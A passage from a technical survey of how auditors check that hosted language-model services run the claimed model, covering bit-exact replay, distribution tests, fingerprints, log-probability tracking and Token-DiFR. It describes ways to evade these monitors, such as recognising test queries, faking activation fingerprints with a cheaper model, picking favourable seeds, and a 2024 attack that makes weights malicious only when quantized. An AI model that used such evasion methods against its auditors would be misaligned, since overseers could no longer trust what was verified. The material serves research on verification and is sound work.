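| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Model of GPU | Llama inference 58–98% slower on an A100, 218% on an older T4 | 32-bit numbers, one GPU |
| *Hawkeye* (Badash and colleagues) | The auditor's processor | 41–53 seconds per 4,096 × 4,096 product, paid by the auditor | Matrix multiplication only |
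| Integer arithmetic | Type of processor | A slightly different model | Provider must serve the integer version |

Bit-equality across machines also allows an audit that needs less computation. In Verde, two or more companies run the same job. If their results differ, each sends a referee the hashes of its intermediate results, and the referee finds the first operation in the computation graph on which they disagree. The referee then recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources that the whole model needs, so an auditor with modest hardware could do this for a very large model. The referee is sure to accept a correct result only if at least one company is honest, and the method fails completely if honest companies' results can differ in the last digit.

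### What a match proves

The strength of a match as evidence depends on what the auditor compares. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, and the outputs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. A short answer can therefore stay the same despite small changes in the arithmetic, and presumably despite small changes in the weights as well, so identical text from a brief exchange is weak evidence that the weights are the same. Identical logits are much stronger evidence, because a change almost anywhere in the network is likely to alter at least one bit of them. If those logits and an agreed seed also determine the token, the provider had no choice in how it answered that request. The result extends to other requests only if the auditor chose the sample at random and the provider could not tell which requests would be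 in it.

Besides losing speed, a provider that supports replay can no longer move a model to a newer GPU, spread it over more chips, or let the software pick the fastest kernel for the current load, unless the reference implementation changes at the same time. The auditor needs the weights, the exact software versions, the full input including any hidden system prompt, and the seed. Many providers regard some of these as trade secrets. Karvonen and colleagues prefer a statistical form of replay because they expect real services to keep using a mix of software and hardware.

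Even if every output matches, the answers may be wrong. If the auditor runs the provider's own software on the same type of chip, any error in that software affects both sets of outputs, so they still match. For example, a kernel that always drops the most probable token is reproducible, and so is a chat template with a missing marker. Someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong, but determinism does help engineers find faults that come and go with the batch size, like the one in Anthropic's approximate top-k, because a given request then either always triggers the fault or never does.

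The natural safeguard is an independently written reference implementation, but independent programmers seldom add numbers in the same order unless they do so on purpose. DeepSeek's engineers adjusted the compiler for their kernel language, TileLang, so that its kernels could match hand-written ones bit for bit, which lets them check each against the other. Matching code this way takes detailed knowledge of it, which outside auditors rarely have.

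Interpretability researchers face the same obstacle. A study run in ordinary research software will fail an equality test against the served model even when both work correctly, because the two systems' kernels add numbers in different orders. The researchers can repeat the study on the provider's reproducible software if it lets them read the activations. Otherwise, they need another way to show that the difference in the bits is harmless.

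## The view that outside testing is enough

Auditors can treat the service as a black box and avoid the need for bit-for-bit matches. They send the same prompts to the service and to a copy they trust, then test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Rounding differences then matter only if they change the text of the answers.

The case for outside testing is largely practical. Anyone with an account can run a test today, sometimes for less than a dollar, without the provider's cooperation or knowledge. The test prompts also pass through the same system as a user's request, including the router, the chat template, any hidden system prompt and the running kernels. An outside test might therefore catch faults that change the answers but leave the weights files intact, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests and the missing marker in Kimi K2's template.

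### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the task as a two-sample problem. The auditor chooses a mix of prompts, draws one sample of answers from the trusted copy and another from the service, and tests the hypothesis that the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, are equal. Counting exact matches is hopeless, because two honest samples of 50-token answers may not share a single identical answer. The test instead counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

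$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within each sample to the similarity between them, averaged over the prompts:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The two answers from each source match in two positions. Comparing each trusted answer with each service answer gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5, so the estimate is $2+2-2(0.5)=3$. If the service had returned the same two answers as the trusted copy, the estimate would have been −1; estimates from a few samples can fall below zero. To judge whether 3 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates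 the estimate each time. The test flags the service if the real split gives a larger value than, say, 95% of the shuffles. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a real test needs many more answers.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). Power is the probability that a test flags a model that has been altered. The test also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for auditors who can't guess what a provider has changed.

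The measure compares outputs one position at a time, so it ignores how words combine. If a service answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often, and a copy answers "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, the measured difference between them is zero. In practice, the test was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

### Surveys of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from what Meta had released, even though the test accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed everything. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. The survey could not show why an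 endpoint had failed. Its results are now a historical record, since the models are old and one of the nine companies withdrew its endpoints that August.

Later surveys looked at other parts of the market, so their failure rates don't form a trend. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer proprietary models in places where the developer does not sell them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed. The test used LLMmap, a tool that compares answers to crafted questions with a database of known models. At two services, requests for GPT-5 produced answers that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The paper treats such a match as evidence of substitution, but not proof.

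Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many developers' models through one interface. They also found undisclosed model substitutions, along with a fault that checking the weights would not reveal. In a scripted conversation of 25 turns, they gave the model an identity and a preference, changed the preference midway, and asked for both at the end. Some gateways' models failed to recall these details, as happens when a gateway drops the early part of a conversation to save tokens.

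### Quantized copies and diluted traffic

Outside tests can detect a different model more easily than a quantized copy of the same model. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model to tell the original from 8-bit copies. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had separated different models with about 98% accuracy, but on the quantized copies accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. Benchmarks were little better at telling the versions apart. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.

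The MMD test also performed poorly. On smaller models its power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the quantized copy. It worked better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy, power fell to about 0.05, the rate at which the test flags honest providers by chance. It is not clear why these results are so much worse than those of Gao and colleagues, since the temperature, answer length and type of prompt were the same. Passing a test with power 0.2 is very weak evidence that a service is unaltered, because four out of five altered services would pass too.

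Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more out of each request. For every prompt they take one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy. The trusted copy then scores all 101 by how far down its own list of likely tokens each answer's tokens fall, on a logarithmic scale. If the service's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100 reference answers, its rank $r$ is 0.63, with ties broken at random. When the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures the departure from even spacing, with the $n$ ranks sorted from lowest to highest:

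$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The auditor asks each question only once and can use ordinary questions from real conversations, so the queries do not look like a test. Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a substitution, and averaged it over every share of queries sent to the substitute, from none to all. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and MMD averaged 0.21. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, neither test averaged above 0.1.

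The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. MMD flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial because the service left out a leading space. With the space restored, MMD flagged it in only 21% of trials. Both tests compare distributions and, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, do not use the random seed, whereas a replay can use the same seed as the provider.

### Log probabilities

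Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Cai and colleagues found these a much stronger signal, sensitive even to quantization, although the values also shifted a little between GPUs and between serving programs. But only seven of the 11 providers they listed returned log probabilities for at least one token in March 2025, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

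Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, show how little text an audit needs when the numbers are available. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in two batches of requests, the statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

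and shuffling the requests between batches again shows whether it is unusually large. On 290 altered copies of five small models, the method scored an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for MMD. (AUC is the chance that an altered copy gets a more suspicious score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing.) It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, and $146 with MMD.

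Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 endpoints at Fireworks. The method reacts to a new GPU or kernel as well as to new weights, and does not try to tell them apart. It also compares a service only with its own past. An auditor who starts it on the day of the audit will learn of later changes, but still needs other evidence that the model analysed was the one in service that day.

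### Cheaper fingerprints

Where a service returns only text, an auditor can still ask questions that different models tend to answer differently but a single model tends to answer the same way each time. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models in four languages to name a random number, colour, animal or city, or to toss a coin. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. Asked for a number from 1 to 100 in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

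In July 2026 Bruckner collected 326,047 such answers from 165 models for $34.44. With the full set of questions, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight questions, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. Each genuine case compared two halves of one model's answers, which favours the test, and accuracy dropped when the reference came from a different provider. Among 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models do. Bruckner lists innocent explanations, such as updated weights or quantization that the developer permits. The method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off, including some flagship products.

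Another fingerprint, *KBF* (2026), uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its wrong answers tend to be repeatable. *AgentProv* (2026) instead uses the model's choice of tool when several would work, because providers' system prompts change the text of answers so much that text-based tests wrongly flag honest companies. It distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in its evaluation.

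### Honest changes that look like substitution

The most serious objection to outside testing, as people usually practise it, is that it can lead to false accusations. The usual test checks whether the service's outputs have exactly the same distribution as the audited model's. Even an honest change of system prompt breaks that equality, so collecting more data makes a false accusation more likely.

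*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, separates honest changes from substitution by how each affects a batch of answers. A change of settings makes all the answers a little more or less surprising to the claimed model, whereas partial substitution puts a few very surprising ones among normal ones. For an answer with tokens $t = 1, \dots, L$, the method computes

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

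where $s_t$ is how surprising the token is to the claimed model at temperature $T$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise. It picks the single temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, run by providers whose settings the auditor did not know. When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. MMD and the rank test, when adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, had zero power in the main comparisons. But *API-TAIL* has odd gaps in what it detects. It usually detected Qwen3.6-27B being served in place of the newer Qwen3.8-27B when one provider ran the older model with default settings, but it had zero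 power when the developer's own platform ran it.

*CertClaim*, from November 2026, demonstrates the problem in coding agents. It tested an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. When the service switched reasoning off, MMD and the rank test rejected it every time. *KBF* wrongly flagged one of the reasoning presets in 67.5% of audits. In *CertClaim*'s wider experiments, *AgentProv* wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration. Loosening the threshold does not help, because several honest changes altered the agent's behaviour more than real tampering did. On one standardized scale, three of the honest configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the weights, including a 4-bit copy, were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away.

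*CertClaim* therefore compares the service with each authorised configuration separately. The auditor runs coding tasks through the claimed model in every configuration $g$ on the list, then runs similar tasks through the service. For each $g$ the method calculates a p-value $p_g$, which is small when the evidence would be surprising from an honest provider using that configuration. It rejects the claim only if every configuration fails:

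$$\max_{g} p_g \le \alpha$$

If an honest provider uses configuration $g^*$, the auditor falsely accuses it only if $p_{g^*}\le\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ however different the other configurations are. A single configuration must explain all the evidence, including how the agent works through a task, how many calls it makes, and how it answers separate questions. Otherwise a quantized copy could pass one measure by resembling the default and another by resembling the version without reasoning.

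In 18 settings with 44 models, *CertClaim* kept false accusations to its 5% limit, within sampling error, and averaged an AUC of 0.992. None of the six older methods averaged above 0.77. *CertClaim* performed worst on merged models, which blend the claimed weights with those of a close relative. When an earlier version of Devstral, a coding model, made up a quarter or less of the blend, the probe most directly sensitive to the weights detected at most 8.3% of cases, however many prompts it used.

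The guarantee also depends on which configurations are listed. A provider that adopts an unlisted configuration will appear to be cheating. If a provider gets dozens of configurations listed, every substitution becomes harder to detect, because the evidence must rule out all of them.

### Reference samples, rare behaviour and recognised tests

Each of these tests compares the service with a reference. For an open model, auditors can run the published weights, as the rank test and *API-TAIL* require. For a closed model, the reference is usually the developer's own service. That is enough to expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the developer is serving the model that an auditor analysed. An auditor with temporary access to the analysed model could save its answers for later comparison, but could not add new prompts after the access ended.

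A developer willing to help could enrol its model with an auditor beforehand. In October 2026 Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed this for services that show a summary of the model's reasoning. A secret key selects a set of vocabulary tokens for each model, and a small add-on to the weights nudges the summaries towards those tokens. The auditor counts them and compares the count $C$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for genuine summaries of the same length:

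$$Z=\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A low score suggests that another model wrote the summary. The check needs no access to the provider's systems once the service is running, and the paper reports that it reliably detects a model of a different family or size. However, it certifies only the summary, so a genuine summary can accompany an answer that a substitute model wrote in a separate process. The scheme also defines a model by its family and size, so a quantized copy still counts as the same model. The paper assesses changes in precision separately.

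Agreement on the sampled prompts is weak evidence about behaviour that the sample is unlikely to contain. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, 250 answers have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one example. Safety audits often concern behaviour this rare, and a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase would show up even less often.

Even common behaviour can differ on tasks that the test doesn't cover. At all three resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, the fingerprint correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MMD found no difference on competition mathematics. But the resellers' accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Under one jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), the resellers scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for Google's service. The cause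 of these differences is unknown. An auditor who relied on the fingerprint would have wrongly assumed that safety results for Google's service also applied to the resellers.

Finally, a provider that recognises a test may treat it differently from other requests. *CertClaim* found that its test was much less likely to detect the subtlest substitutes if the provider recognised most of the direct questions. Tasks drawn from the same projects as users' real work were much harder to recognise than invented ones, so an auditor can reduce this risk by using them. Eliminating it would require something like random checks of real traffic, but the provider has to agree to those, so the auditor loses the independence that made outside testing attractive.

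## The view that replay within a tolerance is enough

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers from real traffic. The provider records each request and its answer. The auditor, who has a copy of the weights, picks some records at random and reruns them on a reference implementation. Advocates of a tolerance don't require the two results to be equal, as advocates of bit-for-bit reproducibility do, but only about as close as two honest servers' results would be to each other. This lets the provider keep its fast kernels and its mixture of chips.

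Supporters of this view argue that cheating changes the results much more than rounding does. A smaller model or a 4-bit copy also affects almost every answer, so a small random sample should expose it. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so replaying a sample of 10,000 tokens should cost no more than a few cents.

### Scoring the provider's tokens

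Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, begins with a specification of the architecture and weights, number format, temperature, top-k and top-p settings, and random seed. It tests the hypothesis that the provider followed this specification and that rounding explains any disagreement with the auditor's results.

Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use the seed to choose tokens with the Gumbel-max method. The software draws a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds it to the token's logit $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

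$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i,\qquad t=\arg\max_i z_i$$

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the softmax formula assigns to it. An auditor who knows the seed can regenerate the same numbers. If the auditor then gets a different token than the provider did, their logits must have differed.

The auditor calculates the totals, finds the winner $\hat t$, and subtracts the total for the token $t^*$ that the provider sent:

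$$s=\min\big(z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}\big)$$

The score is zero when the two agree. If the auditor's top-k or top-p filter would have removed the provider's token, the gap is infinite, so the cap $\Delta_{\max}$ keeps one such token from dominating the average.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Shared noise | Auditor's logit | Auditor's total | Provider's logit | Provider's total |
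|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.94 | 2.24 |
| blue | 0.70 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 1.56 | 2.26 |
| green | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 |

The provider sent "blue" where the auditor would have chosen "red", because the two tokens were nearly tied and small differences in the logits changed their order. The score is $2.30-2.20=0.10$. If the provider had sent "green", the score would have been 2.50, which rounding could hardly explain. The auditor needs only the token from the provider and never sees the provider's logits.

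One score is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores of many tokens. If the next 99 tokens all match, the average falls to 0.001. The auditor then compares this average with averages from servers known to be running the declared model.

Replaying a text takes less work than generating it. To generate 500 tokens, a server runs the network about 500 times, because each token depends on the ones before it. The auditor already has all 500, so a single pass over the prompt and answer produces the logits for every position. Apart from rounding, these are the logits the model would have produced at each step, because each position uses only earlier text. Processing the positions together also uses the chips more fully, and Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for public networks of computers, uses the same saving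 and lets any single honest checker open a dispute by showing that the recomputed values differ from the recorded ones.

### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. Each configuration generated about a million tokens by answering 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens each. Of the five honest configurations, the reference ran vLLM on an NVIDIA H200, and the others varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the serving software. The remaining four configurations each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

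In honest runs, over 98% of tokens generally matched the auditor's. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

| Fault | Tokens that still matched | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 85% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 96% | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.556 | 0.769 |

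The share of matching tokens is a poor test by itself. An honest server with older A100 chips matched 97% of the auditor's tokens, a lower share than the server with the wrong temperature. Even the wrong seed left 85% of tokens unchanged, because at most positions one token is so probable that the sampling noise makes no difference. The evidence comes from the few positions where the choice between tokens is close, so an auditor needs a fairly long text to collect enough of them.

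The AUC of 0.999 for 4-bit weights also makes detection look slightly better than it is, because it includes thresholds at which auditors would wrongly accuse many honest providers. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1% false alarms, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. The 8-bit cache took more tokens to detect. Under the same limit, its AUC was 0.930 with 3,000 tokens and 1.000 with 10,000. On the two smaller models, 1,000 to 5,000 tokens were typically enough.

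The small temperature change went undetected because the honest runs used for comparison came from several hardware setups and varied more than usual. When the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Averaging only the most extreme scores can also help. In one experiment, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average missed this, but the average of the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor looking for rare faults, as Anthropic's engineers were in 2025, would benefit from calculating both averages.

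Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by lowering the temperature of a 4-bit copy of Llama to 0.89, which brought the average back to about the right level. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because lowering the temperature did not make its tokens match the reference model's.

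### Five Llama providers and a tampered model

At temperature zero the noise term vanishes, so the auditor needs no seed. Anyone with the published weights can ask a service for answers at that temperature and check whether it chose the most probable token each time. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they scored their own copies of the model at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and with an 8-bit cache.

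Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache, close to what Groq advertised. Silicon Flow's score was near that of the 8-bit copy, consistent with the 8 bits it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an earlier Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that the provider and the auditor are using different specifications, but not that the provider's answers are worse.

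A dishonest provider could pass this version of the test by serving the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting. To check ordinary traffic, the auditor needs the seeds. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise in the 2026 version of their paper that an auditor who has them can check any logged request after the fact.

The reference must also use the same precision as the served model. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR against a 2024 attack that tampers with a model's weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously in 4-bit form. An auditor who analysed the full-precision copy would find nothing wrong. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged both the tampered models and honest 4-bit deployments. With a clean 4-bit reference, it flagged every tampered checkpoint and no clean one, across three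 fairly small models and two 4-bit formats.

### Fingerprints of the activations

A token reveals little about the calculation behind it, since many slightly different sets of logits lead to the same choice. In several methods, the provider therefore sends a compressed record of the network's internal values along with the text. The auditor replays the text, without needing the seed, and compares the resulting record with the provider's.

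Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations by random projection. If a token has a list $a$ of $D$ activations, the provider multiplies it by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $D$. The auditor does the same with the replayed activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance between the results:

$$f=Pa,\qquad \hat f=P\hat a,\qquad d=\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_2$$

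With $D=4096$ and $k=8$, the provider sends eight numbers in place of 4,096. Each is a weighted sum of all the activations, so a change to any activation usually affects these sums. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projection roughly preserves distances if $k$ is large enough. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 if the auditor allowed at most 1% false alarms.

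An older method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into the coefficients of a polynomial. It needs more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy. To detect an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. When an A100 served Qwen3-30B-A3B and an H200 checked it, the figures rose to 7.25 for Activation-DiFR and 32 for TOPLOC.

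Reports of TOPLOC's accuracy conflict. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) write in *INTELLECT-2* that it reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen and colleagues say that its standard threshold, which is the same for every model, misses changes as small as quantization. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a detection rate of 82.59% for TOPLOC and 96.02% for its own method. But when Karvonen and colleagues fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in using a single threshold.

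*INTELLECT-2* is also the clearest example of replay in regular use. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on text generated by computers that anyone could contribute, so it had to assume that some contributors would cheat. Each contributor sent a TOPLOC fingerprint for every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted machines replayed the texts. The design lets them check a random sample instead of every text, because contributors can't tell which texts will be checked.

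Inference.net, which runs a network of up to 10,000 GPUs belonging to other people, uses log probabilities instead. Under the method described in *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025), each operator returns the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position, which takes 25 to 31 bytes per token. The checker recomputes ten positions by default and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It accepts a p-value of at least 0.95. The threshold can be much higher than it could be for two independent samples because both sets of numbers come from the same text, so an honest operator's values are nearly identical to the checker's. Honest operators running Llama 3.2 3B had p-values above 0.999, compared with about 0.15 for an 8-bit copy and about 0.006 for a 1B model.

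### Who chose the words

A fingerprint can be genuine even if another model wrote the text. A cheating provider could generate an answer with a small model, run the claimed model over it once, and send the fingerprint from that run. The auditor's replay would then match the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" and not of authentic generation. A fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces these internal values when it reads the text, but not that the model sampled the text.

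They argue that such cheating would be pointless because the provider would still have to run the expensive model, but their own figures on one-pass processing suggest it would save money. Suppose an answer costs 100 units to generate with the claimed model and 10 with the small one. If running the claimed model once over the finished text is three to five times as efficient as generating the text with it, that pass costs 20 to 33 units. Cheating then costs 30 to 43 units in total, a saving of more than half. Someone who wanted to change what users read, rather than save money, would be even less deterred by the cost.

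Singh says that *LOGIC* resists this kind of substitution because it checks positions in the generated text. It would catch an operator who reported the small model's log probabilities, but not one who ran the claimed model over the finished text and reported that model's log probabilities. Singh also says that TOPLOC checks only prompt processing, but in Jaghouar and colleagues' system, contributors recorded activations while generating the answer.

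Jaghouar and colleagues added a separate check on sampling. When a model generates text, it gives most of the tokens it chooses a probability close to 1, with progressively fewer at lower values. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens the large model would almost never have chosen. They also require the marker that ends an answer to have a probability above 0.1, because contributors could save work by stopping early. These checks catch crude substitution, but a careful cheat could presumably pass by replacing the few tokens to which the large model gives a very low probability.

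Token-DiFR is much stricter. The seed and the logits together determine each token, so a small model's token scores above zero wherever it differs from the one the claimed model would have sampled. This is the more relevant test for a safety audit. If the analysed model refused 99% of dangerous requests, the auditor wants to know that the same model determines whether users' requests are refused. A fingerprint doesn't show this, because it could accompany either a refusal or a compliant answer.

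Even then, the provider must not be free to choose the seed. Otherwise it might generate ten answers with ten seeds and keep the one it liked, and any of them would pass replay. Customers could send a seed with each request, or both sides could agree on a rule for calculating one. Jaghouar and colleagues calculated a seed from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and used it to assign prompts so that contributors couldn't pick the easy ones.

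### Weights, samplers and honest logs

Replay requires the weights, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on closed ones such as Claude or GPT. The developer of a closed model can check its own servers, or those of a cloud company that hosts the model. Anyone else would need the weights to be available in some protected place. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the customer choose a range of layers for a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from its operator, to recompute and compare with the recorded values. Recomputing only those layers keeps the job small enough for the protected hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) would have the provider commit to its full-precision model and to the logits it used, then prove cryptographically how far those logits were from the full-precision model's.

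The auditor must also know exactly how the provider samples tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that the core sampling code is usually a few dozen lines, and they recommend that companies serving open models adopt a common version. Replay is harder with speculative decoding, which often doubles or triples speed by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the large model accepts or replaces. The server would have to log whether each token was accepted, replaced or added at the end, and the auditor would have to run both models. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a procedure for this but have not tested it.

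Replay is only useful if the logs match what users received. A provider could send users answers from a different model, log answers from the analysed one, and pass every replay. Customers who keep their own copies can expose this for their own requests. For a whole data centre, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting devices on every cable to the outside world to hash all the traffic and give the hashes to the auditor. The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the provider must produce the matching data for replay in a secure cluster that hides it from the auditor. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

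The scheme is designed for international agreements and depends on physical surveillance of the building, so that no traffic bypasses the devices. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Agents that use outside tools receive inputs that no replay can reproduce, such as the contents of a web page that has since changed. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) deals with this by recording what the tool returned and feeding the same value into the replay. The auditor can then check what the model did with the value, but not whether the website ever returned it.

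Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shares the concern raised in *Hawkeye* that a provider could exploit a tolerance, for example to hide messages in outputs, change its software without reporting it, or add undeclared work to a batch. Cankaya found that an auditor can exactly reproduce the results of ordinary fast serving software, provided that the software avoids atomic operations and the provider reports enough about how it ran. Software emulation reproduced the results of several types of NVIDIA GPU without access to the same hardware. If this works at production scale, providers could keep their fast kernels without needing a tolerance, but they would have to record much more detailed logs.

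## The view that the two implementations should be tested or proved equivalent

Auditors who study an open model usually load the same weights file as the companies that serve it, but run different code. Much research uses Hugging Face's Transformers library, which implements each network fairly directly. vLLM, SGLang and the large providers' private software implement the same networks in ways that run faster. Many compiler researchers therefore think auditors should check that the two implementations are equivalent. If the weights match and both programs compute the same function, their logits can differ only because of rounding.

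Bug reports support this view. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies 70 resolved reports of "silent errors" in vLLM and SGLang, in which the server keeps answering but its answers get worse. In one case, vLLM applied Gemma 3's sliding window, which limits how far back a layer can look, to every layer. Accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell by nearly 30%. No error message appeared, and developers spent months looking in the wrong place. The hash of the weights would have matched throughout. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a survey of 929 bugs in five serving programs, of which more than 35% caused no crash. It also cites another analysis in which existing tests missed most of the bugs.

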